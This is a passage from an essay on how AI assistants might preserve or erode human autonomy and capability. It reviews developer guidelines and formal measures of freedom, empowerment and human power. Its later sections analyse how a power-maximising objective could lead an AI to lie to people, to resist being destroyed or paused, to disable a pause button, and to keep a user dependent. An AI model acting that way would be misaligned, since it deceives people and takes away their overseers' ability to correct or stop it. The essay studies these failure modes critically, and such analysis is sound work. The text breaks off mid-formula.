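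Nussbaum's rule that a surrogate may vote for someone who cannot choose is closer to the older approach. *Equality, Freedom, and/or Justice for All* (2009) remarks that her emphasis on guardianship is a challenge for disability studies, which tends to emphasise self-representation. The disagreement would matter much more if the guardian were an AI, because an AI that voted for everyone who had come to depend on it could decide elections, whereas a parent who votes for one adult child has only two votes.

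In supported decision-making, a person makes her own decisions with help from a friend, relative or trained volunteer, who gathers information, explains it plainly, talks through the consequences and helps her tell others what she has decided. Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell reviewed the subject in 2013 and found very little evidence about whether this support improved people's decisions or gave them more control. They also warned that supporters could use it to manipulate the people they were helping. In small Australian pilot schemes, participants reportedly gained confidence, but the organisers had trouble finding supporters for isolated people.

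Better evidence comes from a related practice in psychiatry, the joint crisis plan, in which a patient who is well agrees with her clinicians on what should happen if she becomes ill again. In a trial of 160 people by Henderson and colleagues (2004), 13 percent of those with a plan later had compulsory treatment or admission under mental health law, compared with 27 percent of those without one. Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) found no significant effect on compulsory admissions in a larger trial of 569 people, and suspected that clinicians had not fully taken part. Molyneaux and colleagues (2019) pooled the available trials and estimated that crisis plans reduced compulsory admissions by about a quarter. Planning ahead therefore seems to reduce coercion, but the effect probably depends on whether the more powerful party takes the plan seriously.

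An AI could be a good supporter because it has unlimited time and could help the isolated people whom the Australian organisers struggled to reach. But it would also increase the risk of manipulation. Article 12 requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and calls for measures to be as short as possible and regularly reviewed by an independent body. A developer could adopt all of these for an AI that helps people make decisions. Many states already accept that a woman with a serious cognitive disability should get help to make her own decisions, so it would be strange to give Anna less because her helper is very intelligent.

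### What developers tell their models

Anthropic wrote rules for such cases in the new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The constitution asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, including choices Claude would not make, and to care about their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and that is fine, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

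The late 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, allow a model to push back politely when a request goes against the user's best interests, judged from the context and her stated long-term goals. The model should still respect her final decision. In October 2025 OpenAI added a principle on respecting real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

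Both companies therefore start from the adult rule. Anthropic gives its model somewhat more room to judge, since the model has to consider what a user would endorse on reflection, whereas OpenAI gives more weight to the goals the user has stated. Anthropic's approach could protect a user who has never mentioned any goals, but its model would have to guess more about what she wants.

Neither approach would clearly stop Anna's handover. She has reflected on her reliance and endorses it, and her stated goal is to garden. The rules also mostly guide a model's behaviour within a conversation, while her abilities would fade over years of individually reasonable requests. A capability standard would also require checking whether she could still go back to making her own decisions, which neither approach tests directly.

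### Training for flourishing

Several groups of researchers proposed in 2026 that developers should aim for more than satisfying requests. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call for AI systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. They compare this to psychology's shift from studying only illness to studying what makes lives go well. They warn that their proposal could lead to paternalism if a system had hidden assumptions about the good life and nudged everyone to live by them. To prevent this, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from imposing goals on them.

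Consent alone would not protect Anna, because she has authorised everything. But Laukkonen and colleagues also say that users and communities must keep the capacity to decide what the system pursues, which is close to a capability standard. If they mean this literally, a system that let that capacity decline would have failed, even if its user had freely agreed to use it.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose more narrowly that every provider of language models should offer at least one mode optimised for long-term well-being, which users could switch on. Developers now train models largely on which of two answers people prefer at the time, and this rewards flattery. They would also measure delayed outcomes, such as whether people regret what they did and whether they make progress towards their goals. A user would choose whether the model acts as a concierge that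 carries out tasks, a collaborator that thinks with her or a coach that challenges her. The model would have to give reasons for its pushback, and she could always override it.

The right to override it means this still treats people as adults, but those who most need coaching may choose to have things done for them instead. Some of the suggested measures also have the same weakness as satisfaction, because after ten years Anna may not be able to imagine the alternative well enough to regret her handover. Anderson and colleagues list reduced self-efficacy and gradual over-reliance among the harms that today's tests overlook, and we would learn more about Anna by measuring those than by measuring regret.

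### The AI as fiduciary

A third proposal borrows from the law of trust. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, must act loyally in the interests of a person who relies on her. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that when companies design conversational AI to seem like a personal adviser, the AI should have the duties of one. It would disclose conflicts of interest, protect private information and stop prolonging conversations at the expense of the user's mental health. Erickson suggests that in practice these duties could fall on the companies.

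Erickson anticipates the objection that such an AI would be overbearing. For example, it might refuse to recommend a vape because vaping is unhealthy. He replies that it could refuse egregious requests and still give information that might harm the user, along with a warning. He would decide which harms it should prevent by considering how severe, likely and immediate they are and whether they affect other people. By these criteria, the case for preventing someone from losing the ability to run her own life is weak, because the harm is severe but slow and falls mainly on her.

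A duty of loyalty would help with a company that profits from dependence, because it would forbid Anna's AI from encouraging her to hand over more decisions in order to increase her subscription. The duty would do much less to restrain a guardian that has no selfish motive and sincerely believes she is better off in its care. Erickson's examples of fiduciaries include parents as well as investment advisers, so calling the AI a fiduciary does not settle whether it should treat Anna like a child or like a client.

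Trust law has a rule that would help. In England, since *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), an adult who is the only person entitled to the property in a trust can end the trust and take the property, even if whoever set it up wanted the trustees to keep it for longer. Provided she has the mental capacity, she can do this even if the trustees are wise and honest and would manage the money far better than she will. An equivalent rule for AI would give Anna the right to end the arrangement at any time, and would give her helper a reason to make sure she stayed able to use that right.

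## Comparing sets of options

Even if Anna can dismiss her AI whenever she likes, it has to decide what to offer her in the meantime. If its developers told it to expand her capabilities, it must tell whether one set of options is larger or better than another. This is easy when one set contains the other. If Anna can still do everything she could before and can now also visit her brother, her capability set has grown. But most real changes add some options and remove others. If Anna moved to the city, she might have a choice of jobs, but she would lose the garden. Neither set contains the other, so the AI needs another rule to compare them.

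### Why three simple axioms lead to counting

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a way to rank sets purely by the freedom of choice they offer, leaving aside how much anyone would enjoy the results. They proposed three axioms, or basic requirements:

- No choice: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them leaves anything to choose.
- Some choice: two options together offer more freedom than either of them alone.
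- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, does not change how they rank.

They also assume that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

Each axiom sounds reasonable, but together they allow sets to be ranked only by how many options they contain. An example with four ways for Anna to spend a Saturday shows why.

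1. By the no-choice axiom, {gardening} and {painting} are equal.
2. Add swimming to both. By independence, {gardening, swimming} equals {painting, swimming}.
3. By the no-choice axiom, {swimming} and {chess} are equal. Add painting to both, and {painting, swimming} equals {painting, chess}.
4. So {gardening, swimming} equals {painting, chess}, although the two sets have nothing in common.

Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size rank equally. For sets of different sizes, the some-choice axiom ranks {gardening, swimming} above {gardening}. Adding painting to both keeps that order, so {gardening, swimming, painting} ranks above {gardening, painting}. Since all sets of two rank equally, this set of three ranks above every set of two. The same step works for larger sets.

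Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result mainly to the no-choice axiom. He keeps that axiom and weakens the other two, so that an extra option could leave freedom unchanged and removing a shared option could alter a ranking. The only rankings that satisfy the no-choice axiom and the two weakened ones count options up to some cap and ignore any beyond it. Counting is a natural answer if we know only that the options differ, but an AI that has lived with Anna for years knows much more about them.

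### Near-duplicates and dreadful options

*On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) compares ten ways of walking to work with one way of walking and one of cycling. Counting options ranks the ten walks higher, though most people would say that someone who can walk or cycle has more choice. The problem comes from the independence axiom, which requires two equal sets to stay equal when the same option is added to both. Walking on the right-hand pavement and cycling are equal when each is the only option, so they must stay equal when walking on the left-hand pavement is added to both, even though one person can then choose only which pavement to walk on.

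Sen attacked the no-choice axiom. He imagined being allowed to hop home on one leg but not to walk, or to walk but not to hop, and thought it absurd to call himself equally free in both cases. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) reports his conclusion that effective freedom "cannot be disassociated from our preferences". The same problem arises with larger sets. Foster adapts an example of Sen's in which one set contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting the options ranks the two sets equally, and adding a dreadful option to the second would rank it higher.

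Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had already shown that we cannot keep the no-choice axiom and simply stop counting options that nobody would want. They called an option significant if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would prefer it to everything else in the set. Suppose that adding a significant option always increases freedom, adding an insignificant one never changes it, and every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}, because walking is significant, and the same freedom as {walk}, because hopping is insignificant. But under the no-choice axiom {walk} and {hop} offer equal freedom, so {walk, hop} would have to offer more freedom than itself. Anyone who wants to ignore worthless options in this way has to give up the no-choice axiom and take the quality of options into account.

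### Keeping options open for later tastes

The simplest way to take quality into account is to value a set by its best option. But then Anna's whole capability set is worth no more than her favourite life on its own, so an AI that knew her favourite could remove every other option without lowering the set's value. Valuing sets this way would protect her no better than a satisfaction standard does.

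The economist David Kreps gave a reason to value options that Anna would not choose today, which is that she may want them later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set now and an option from it later, and who never mind having more options. If their choices between sets meet certain conditions, they behave as if they had several possible future tastes and valued each set by the best option it would offer under each taste. Kenneth Arrow later used a version with probabilities to measure freedom:

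V(A) = p₁ · max u₁(a) + p₂ · max u₂(a) + … + pₘ · max uₘ(a)

Here p₁ is the probability that the person will have taste 1, u₁(a) is how good option a would be for her if she had that taste, and each maximum is taken over the options in A.

In an invented example, Anna enjoys gardening, and her AI estimates a 30 percent chance that she will come to prefer paid work. It can arrange either set G or set W for her.

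| Way of living | Rating if she still prefers gardening (70%) | Rating if she comes to prefer work (30%) | In G | In W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose garden | 9 | 2 | yes | no |
| Vegetable garden | 8 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Orchard | 8 | 1 | yes | no |
| Water garden | 7 | 2 | yes | no |
| Her old job | 2 | 9 | no | yes |

Counting favours G by four options to two. So does the best-option rule with her present taste, by nine to eight. Kreps's rule favours W:

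V(G) = 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9

V(W) = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.3

The result depends on the 30 percent chance that Anna will want to work. If the AI put that chance below one in eight, Kreps's rule would favour G as well. The AI could lower the chance itself by praising her roses and never mentioning her old colleagues. Once it was certain that she would always want to garden, the rule would reduce to the best-option rule. Foster notes that the formula can reduce to counting the options if every possible ranking of them is equally likely, so complete ignorance about her future tastes is no better. Developers could partly guard against manipulation by basing the probabilities on how tastes change among similar people who have no such AI.

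Anna's choices would not settle which tastes to include, because in Kreps's model different lists of tastes can explain the same choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) removes this ambiguity by modelling choices among a richer range of sets. It also allows for people who sometimes prefer fewer options, like the man who installs software to stop himself sending messages while drunk. An AI told only to enlarge people's option sets would wrongly refuse to help him.

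The value of an extra option also depends on when Anna has to choose. Suppose she can have the rose garden or her old job, and the AI could add a part-time job with a small garden, which she would rate six under either taste. If she can wait until she knows what she wants, she will never choose the part-time job, so by Kreps's rule it adds nothing. But if she has to commit now, it is the only option that cannot leave her with a two. Sen made a similar point about safe options. The example suggests that an AI could sometimes help Anna more by letting her postpone a decision than by finding her another option.

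### Measuring variety

Kreps's rule gives no credit for near-duplicates unless somebody might care about the difference. Measures of diversity deal with them directly. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, developed theirs with biological species in mind. They list the features that matter, give each feature f a weight λ, and add up the weights of all the features that at least one member of the set S has:

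v(S) = Σ λ_f, for every feature f found in S

Each feature counts once, however many members of the set have it. Their later chapter *Diversity* gives the example of whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. If being a mammal is the only shared feature that matters, a whale and a shark together are worth the sum of their separate values, while a whale and a rhinoceros are worth less than their sum, because both are mammals.

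The same formula works for Anna's journey to work. If walking and cycling each have a weight of 4, and each route has a weight of 0.1, then ten walking routes score 4 + 10 × 0.1 = 5, while one walking route and one cycling route score 4 + 4 + 2 × 0.1 = 8.2.

This fixes the problem of duplicates but not the problem of dreadful options. A life in a prison, on a desert island or in a coal mine would still count as a diverse set of options. The weights could reflect how good each feature is, but then somebody has to judge that. There may also be many weights to set, because ten options can share features in 1,023 different combinations, each of which might need its own. Judging how much each pair of options differs takes at most 90 numbers, but Nehring and Puppe show that this is enough only when the features overlap in certain orderly ways.

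### Letting people decide how much choice matters

People also differ in how much they care about variety. Fayard and colleagues propose a measure that takes this into account as well as how much a person values each life. They describe a life by its ratings on several functionings, such as health and mobility. For a capability set A, they take the region D(A), which contains every combination of ratings that some life in A equals or beats on all functionings. They then add up the value of the whole region:

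Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, over all a in D(A)

The function v measures how much the person values a life, and φ represents her attitude to freedom. If φ rises steeply, the best lives dominate the total. If it flattens out, lives of lower value count for relatively more, which favours a broad and balanced set.

They compare three sets of lives, rating each life on two functionings and taking v to be the sum of the two ratings. The first set has one life, rated (10, 3). The second has eight, running from (1, 8) to (8, 1). The third has two, rated (2, 10) and (5, 5).

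| Attitude to freedom | One life | Eight lives | Two lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = v², the best lives dominate | **1,540** | 1,302 | 1,475.8 |
| φ = v | 195 | 204 | **210** |
| φ = √v, lower-valued lives count for more | 74.03 | **83.95** | 83.55 |

Each set ranks first in one row, although the lives and their values are the same in every row. An AI using this measure would therefore need to know φ, and Fayard and colleagues leave how to find it to later work. Their general method also becomes impractical when there are many options, because each option that no other option beats doubles the number of calculations.

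Anna faces a more serious difficulty because φ is a preference, and preferences can adapt. After years of finding decisions tiring, she might sincerely report a preference under which a slightly better garden makes up for losing most of her other options. The measure also gives no credit for a life that scores zero on any functioning, such as a hermit's life rated zero for company, because it adds no area to the region. This holds even for someone who longs to live as a hermit.

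### Leaving some sets unranked

All these measures give every set a score, so they can compare any two. Sen was willing to use a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. The most cautious partial ordering ranks one set above another only when the first contains the second. This requires no judgement about the quality of the options, but it gives very little guidance. With five options, it leaves about 60 percent of the possible pairs of sets unranked, and with ten options almost 90 percent.

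If we know how a person ranks the individual options, we can rank many more pairs of sets. Under a rule Sen proposed in 1991, set A ranks at least as high as set B if A's best option is at least as good as B's best, its second-best is at least as good as B's second-best, and so on for every option in B. Foster calculates that with five options, this rule leaves only about 15 percent of pairs unranked. The rule's weakness is that it relies on a single ranking of the options, which might be one Anna formed by adapting to her circumstances.

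Foster's own version allows for several possible tastes. Set A ranks at least as high as set B if A's best option is at least as good as B's under every taste. This leaves G and W unranked, because G is better if Anna still prefers gardening and W is better if she comes to prefer work. But if W contained the rose garden instead of the vegetable garden, its best option would equal G's under the first taste and score nine to G's two under the second. W would then rank above G despite having half as many options, and the AI would not have to estimate any probabilities.

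### The machine's dilemma

An AI that counts options can raise its score by planting two new kinds of garden for Anna while closing off her old job. An AI that weights options by their value needs someone to set the weights. If Anna sets them, they may reflect wants she has lowered to fit her life. Jones and Sugden would ask what reasonable people in her position might prefer, but then someone has to decide who is reasonable. If the AI sets the weights, it is judging what is good for her, which the capability standard was supposed to leave to her.

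This judgement is less intrusive than choosing a life for Anna, because an AI that considers work worth keeping available does not make her work. But when it gives up her orchard to get her old job back, it makes a trade-off for her that she might have made differently.

Partial orderings solve part of this problem. The AI could make only those changes that count as improvements under every taste on its list, and ask Anna about the rest. It would not have to guess how likely each taste is or weigh one against another. But somebody would still have to write the list. If it includes every conceivable taste, even a taste for hopping home, the AI can only check whether one set of options contains the other. Each taste the developers leave out lets the AI decide more cases without asking Anna, but requires another judgement about what people might want. Leaving out the taste for hopping is harmless.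 But if the developers left out the wish to work, on the grounds that Anna seems happy in her garden, the AI could close off her job for good.

Arrow thought that freedom must provide a complete ordering of sets of options if the concept is "to have any operational meaning". An assistant that can stop and ask does not need a complete ordering, but a machine that maximises a single score does. Its designers have to settle every comparison in advance, whether they use channel capacity (how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next) or a weighted index like those of development economists.

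The lack of guidance does the most harm to people who are already dependent. Suppose that giving Anna back control of her money would let her make her own plans but would also make her a little poorer. People with some tastes would consider that a loss, so the partial ordering doesn't rank the two sets of options, and the AI has to ask her. She is content with her current situation and says no, so she stays dependent. A partial ordering therefore works better as a limit on what an AI may take away than as a guide to what it should give back, because removing an option can never count as an improvement.

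## Turning human power into a machine objective

Some researchers have tried to give machines a single score to maximise, without needing a list of valuable capabilities. The score measures a person's power by how the world would respond to her actions. An AI could in principle calculate it for Anna without asking what she wants, so her contentment would not affect the result.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

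The oldest of these measures is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one quantity that could tell any animal or robot whether its situation was improving. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. To put a number on this, they borrowed the idea of channel capacity, which is the largest amount of information that a communication line can carry. A person's actions are the message sent, and what she perceives some steps later is the message received. Her empowerment is the capacity of the channel between them, in bits:

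E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions she takes over the next few steps, and S is what she perceives at the end. The mutual information I(A; S) is how much S reveals about A on average. It depends on how often she takes each sequence, so the formula uses the frequencies that give the largest value. Later researchers usually let S be the state of the world, whether or not she perceives it.

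Suppose Anna has a remote control with four buttons for her living room. If each button reliably has a different effect, her empowerment over one press is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two buttons do the same thing, it falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If an AI sets the room as it thinks best whichever button she presses, her empowerment is zero. Unreliable buttons also lower it. With two buttons that each work nine times in ten and otherwise do what the other should, she has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

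The formula uses the pattern of actions only to measure the channel. *Empowerment* (2013), a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani, points out that this pattern differs from how an empowerment-driven agent actually behaves. Like a capability, Anna's empowerment therefore depends on what she could bring about, whether or not she ever does.

But the formula doesn't measure whether she gets what she wants. If her two buttons always did the opposite of their labels, she would have a full bit of empowerment, almost twice as much as with the buttons that work nine times in ten. Her score would be the same whether or not she learned to press the wrong button on purpose.

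### Assistants that try to empower people

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested in 2017 that robots could follow rules based on empowerment in place of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. One rule was to keep the human's empowerment high. Empowerment is measured as a channel capacity, which is hard to calculate, so later researchers used approximations. According to Heitzig and Potham, Du and colleagues (2020) measured how widely a person's final situations would vary if she acted at random, while Myers and colleagues (2024) had a learning system estimate how much her actions influence the future. Both groups wanted an assistant that could help people without working out their goals, and tested the idea mainly in simple simulated worlds.

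Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the goal of increasing human power to code completion, where a language model suggests the next piece of a program as someone types. Much of a program is routine text, predictable from what comes before, so a programmer has little influence on what the program will become while she types it. The assistant should therefore write the routine parts for her and stop where she has a real choice to make.

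To train such an assistant, Ellis and colleagues took 4,138 finished programs written by an AI model and cut each one off at a random point. A language model then estimated how likely the text after the cut was. They kept the longest stretch whose overall probability stayed above a threshold and trained the assistant to suggest it, so nobody had to rate any suggestions. In tests with another model playing the programmer, the method raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192 percent over an assistant trained by ordinary imitation.

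Eighteen people then tried two assistants on a programming problem, for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the special training, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens (short pieces of text).

| | Trained to empower | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
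| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the eighteen said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results show that people like an assistant that interrupts less and leaves them less to delete. They are weaker evidence about empowerment itself, because the empowering assistant made fewer and shorter suggestions, and people might have liked any assistant that did so. The assistant's strongest result with people is also a satisfaction measure, and Ellis and colleagues did not test what the programmers could do afterwards without help.

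The method also treats predictable choices as ones people don't need to make themselves, which is reasonable for brackets and variable names in code but not for much of life. If Anna has renewed her lease every year for a decade, her next renewal is easy to predict, but where she lives is still one of her most important decisions. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that act automatically when the person would predictably have taken the same action. The better such an agent predicted Anna's choices, the fewer it would leave to her, and if it predicted them perfectly, it would leave her none.

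### From influence to goals

An AI could also raise Anna's empowerment by giving her influence over things that don't matter. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this with a small example. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The AI can choose between an arrangement in which she can reach any of the four goals and one in which she can reach none of them but can flip the switches on a board of seven.

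With the seven switches, she can flip any one or none at each step, which gives her eight choices. Over three steps that makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. When she can reach her goals, she can reach one of four at one of three moments, or none, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches. The gap grows without limit as the AI adds switches and time, so a person kept dependent but given many trivial options could score very well.

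Heitzig had already proposed a different measure with Ram Potham, an independent researcher. Citing Sen's capability approach, Heitzig and Potham define power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. A goal is any condition of the world that a person might want. For each goal g, the AI estimates C_g, the chance that she would attain it if she pursued it, reduced somewhat if it would take a long time. Her power is:

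I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + C_N^ζ)

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which makes reliable goals count for more than uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. The following examples use that value and ignore delay.

| Situation | Sum inside the logarithm | Power |
|---|---|---|
| She can attain any of four goals for certain | 4 × 1² = 4 | 2 bits |
| She has an even chance of attaining any of eight goals | 8 × (½)² = 2 | 1 bit |
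| One outcome happens whatever she does | 1² = 1 | 0 bits |
| One of four outcomes happens at random, whatever she does | 4 × (¼)² = ¼ | −2 bits |

The second person would have as much power as the first if the exponent were 1. The last row shows one of Heitzig and Potham's reasons for choosing 2. With that exponent, someone whose outcome is left entirely to chance scores exactly as far below zero as someone with complete control over the same four outcomes scores above it.

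The measure gives the right answer about the switches, as long as flipping them is not on the list of goals. It also accounts for how people really behave, because C_g comes from a model of the person that includes her mistakes and limited knowledge. For example, a door that Anna doesn't know how to open adds little to her power.

Because every goal counts equally, the measure gives voting itself no more weight than a trivial goal such as whistling upside down. Voting could gain weight by helping people attain other goals, but a single vote hardly ever changes who governs. Heitzig and Potham mention a variant in which the AI also measures the power of groups to attain shared goals. This would do better because a million voters can together replace a government, even though none of them can do it alone.

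The list of goals therefore largely determines what counts, as Nussbaum's list does. Forty goals about washing liquid could outweigh one about where Anna lives. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poor choice of goals could distort the measure, and that an AI might manipulate the choice. They suggest avoiding a separate list by counting every possible state of the world as a goal, but then the position of each speck of dust in a room would matter as much as whether the room was clean. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely the person is to hold them, which would bring back the problem of adaptive preferences.

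### What the objective would make an AI do

Heitzig and Potham would have an AI choose its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, rather than always take the one that scores highest. They propose this because their measure of human power will almost certainly miss some important aspects of it. They then work out what such an AI would tend to do in a few simple situations.

The machine would limit the number of options it offers. Suppose Anna is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other option. With five options her power is 1.8 bits. It peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options and falls to 1.5 with 100, because she so often picks the wrong one. This is an improvement on empowerment, which would favour the longest menu possible, but Anna would pick what she wanted from the 19 only 53 percent of the time. Someone who dislikes mistakes would want a higher exponent.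 With an exponent of 5, the best menu has about five options and she chooses correctly 83 percent of the time.

The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In the paper's example, a person makes a mistake in one step out of ten, and each step of delay makes the goal worth 1 percent less to her. If the AI obeys at once, her capability for the goal is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm first, her capability rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because the added delay would reduce it more than the extra safety would raise it. The AI has a further reason to ask before doing anything irreversible, because obeying takes away her chance to change her mind. But it eventually obeys, because otherwise she could not attain the goal at all.

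An AI with this objective would also make binding commitments about how it will respond to Anna, because people can plan better when they know what a machine will do. But in the case that Heitzig and Potham prove, the AI commits to the behaviour it would have chosen anyway. Anna could learn from such a commitment when her AI will unlock the front door, but the commitment would not stop the AI from locking the door whenever it calculated that this would increase her power in the long run.

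The same calculation can make the AI paternalistic. It would give someone the means to harm herself only if it calculated that she most probably wouldn't use them that way. Death ends all her power, so an AI that gives a lot of weight to the future could decide to keep her from climbing mountains or driving. Williamson's humanoids started with rules like these. How far the AI went would depend on how strongly its designers chose to make it discount the future.

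Heitzig and Potham also list consequences that many people would dislike more:

- **Manipulating beliefs.** If everyone would save water during a drought provided they thought their neighbours were doing so, the AI might tell them that their neighbours were, even if it was false.
- **Protecting itself.** The AI would usually prevent people from destroying it, and would sometimes prevent them from pausing it, because they would lose its help.
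- **Gaining power over people.** An AI that did research for people and told them everything it found could still gain more than they did, because only the AI would understand some of the results.

They say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since the AI causes them only when doing so increases human power as the objective measures it. That defence is weak, given their own doubts about the measure. Someone who saves water because of a lie has lost something even if she attains more of her goals. To address the lying, they suggest penalising the AI when people's beliefs about one another differ from its predictions.

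### Four bits with the AI, one bit without

The measure can also favour dependence on the AI. Suppose Anna could attain eight goals before she had an AI, which gave her 3 bits of power. After ten years she can attain 16 goals with the AI's help (4 bits), but only two without it (1 bit). Heitzig and Potham's basic measure gives her 4 bits, because the AI calculates what she can attain using a forecast of its own behaviour, in which it continues to help. The measure would therefore rate her as more powerful than before she had the AI, even though she can now attain less on her own.

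The AI would also have little reason to teach Anna anything, although Heitzig and Potham expect it to teach people useful skills. If the AI already manages her money reliably, learning to manage it herself would add nothing to her 16 goals.

Their remedy, suggested in an appendix, is to make the AI assume a fixed chance of breaking down and becoming useless at every step, larger than the rate at which it discounts the future. The effect of this depends on how the AI adds up power over time. For one person, and with the remaining settings at 1, it tries to minimize the sum, over all future periods, of 1 divided by the number of goals she can attain, with later periods counting for less. Periods in which she has very few options therefore add a lot to the sum.

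In each period, Anna adds 1/16 to the sum while the AI is helping her and 1/2 when it isn't. If she had stayed independent, she would have added 1/8 throughout. An AI that expects never to fail prefers 1/16 to 1/8. But if a share q of the future, weighted in this way, will be without the AI, her average is:

(1 − q) × 1/16 + q × 1/2

This equals 1/8 when q is 1/7. If the AI expects to be gone for more than a seventh of the weighted future, it will prefer that she stay independent. An AI that discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and assumes a 1 percent yearly chance of breaking down for good, gives about half the weight to years after it has broken down. The table compares three possible lives, with each average converted back into bits.

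| Anna's life | Goals with the AI | Goals without it | Power if the AI never fails | Power if half the weighted future is without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Dependent | 16 | 2 | 4 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Helped and taught | 16 | 8 | 4 bits | 3.4 bits |

The assumption reverses the ranking of the first two lives and gives the AI a strong reason to teach. It formalizes the question of what Ruth could still do if her meal service stopped. But if designers set the assumed failure rate far above the real one, the AI might refuse to give help that people could sensibly rely on, as most people rely on piped water.

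Anna's AI also has the keys to her house, and it could harm her by becoming corrupt as well as by breaking down. Heitzig and Potham's appendix includes a second assumption to address this, that the AI might become corrupt and start trying to minimise human power. An AI that took this possibility seriously would have a reason to give up its access to her accounts and doors while it was still benevolent, in a way it could not undo once corrupt. This comes close to Pettit's demand that people's options should not depend on anyone's goodwill. Heitzig and Potham suggest both remedies only briefly and did not test either.

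Without the remedies, dependence could also cost Anna her power to switch the AI off. A working pause button increases her power by doubling the number of goals she can attain, since she can also choose whether the AI runs. Once dependent, she can attain 32 goals while the AI is running and four while it is paused. If the AI disables the button, she can attain 16. By the same calculation as before, and ignoring discounting, the AI does better to leave the button working only if it expects Anna to pause it less than a seventh of the time. If she could attain eight goals without the AI instead of two, it would do better to leave the button working however often it expected her to use it. The AI's incentive to stop her from trying to live without it would therefore grow as she became more dependent.

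Another approach is to fix the point of comparison in the past. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for people who take advice from an AI. It takes what the person could have attained alone at the outset and subtracts what she can now expect, judged by her original values. An AI could not improve its score by persuading Anna to want less. But the index also counts a benevolent adviser's help, so a generous guardian could still offset her lost abilities in the score.

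Heitzig and Potham also describe using their measure more modestly, as a limit on an AI that otherwise does what its user asks. The AI could do anything that did not lower people's power in the long run. This would protect someone who was still independent. But Anna already depends on the AI, so the limit would start from the 4 bits she has with it, and a return to her old life at 3 bits would count as a loss. The AI would have to make its assumptions about failure before setting the starting point.

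### When one person's power reduces another's

The economist Kaushik Basu pointed out that Sen's approach runs into difficulty because what one person can achieve depends on what others choose. If a garden centre has one vacancy, either Anna or her neighbour can get the job, but not both. The job would still appear on each person's list of options, so adding up the lists would exaggerate what people can achieve together. An AI could make this error worse by promising everyone the same scarce things.

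Heitzig and Potham deal with part of this by including other people in C_g. To estimate Anna's chance of attaining a goal, the AI averages over the goals that everyone else might be pursuing. Suppose the neighbour applies for the job half the time, and the employer picks one of them at random when both apply. Anna's chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and with an exponent of 2 the job adds about 0.56 to her sum instead of 1. This estimate is accurate only if the AI's model of the neighbour is accurate.

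Other people also make life less predictable. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent's empowerment falls when it deals with someone whose behaviour it can't predict. In simulations, agents that maximised their empowerment kept out of one another's way, which is useful for avoiding collisions. But an assistant that maximised Anna's empowerment might, for the same reason, steer her away from relatives whose behaviour is hard to predict. Heitzig and Potham's preference for reliable goals could have a similar effect, unless enough of the goals on the list involve other people.

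When interests conflict, an AI needs a rule for weighing one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power into a single total:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

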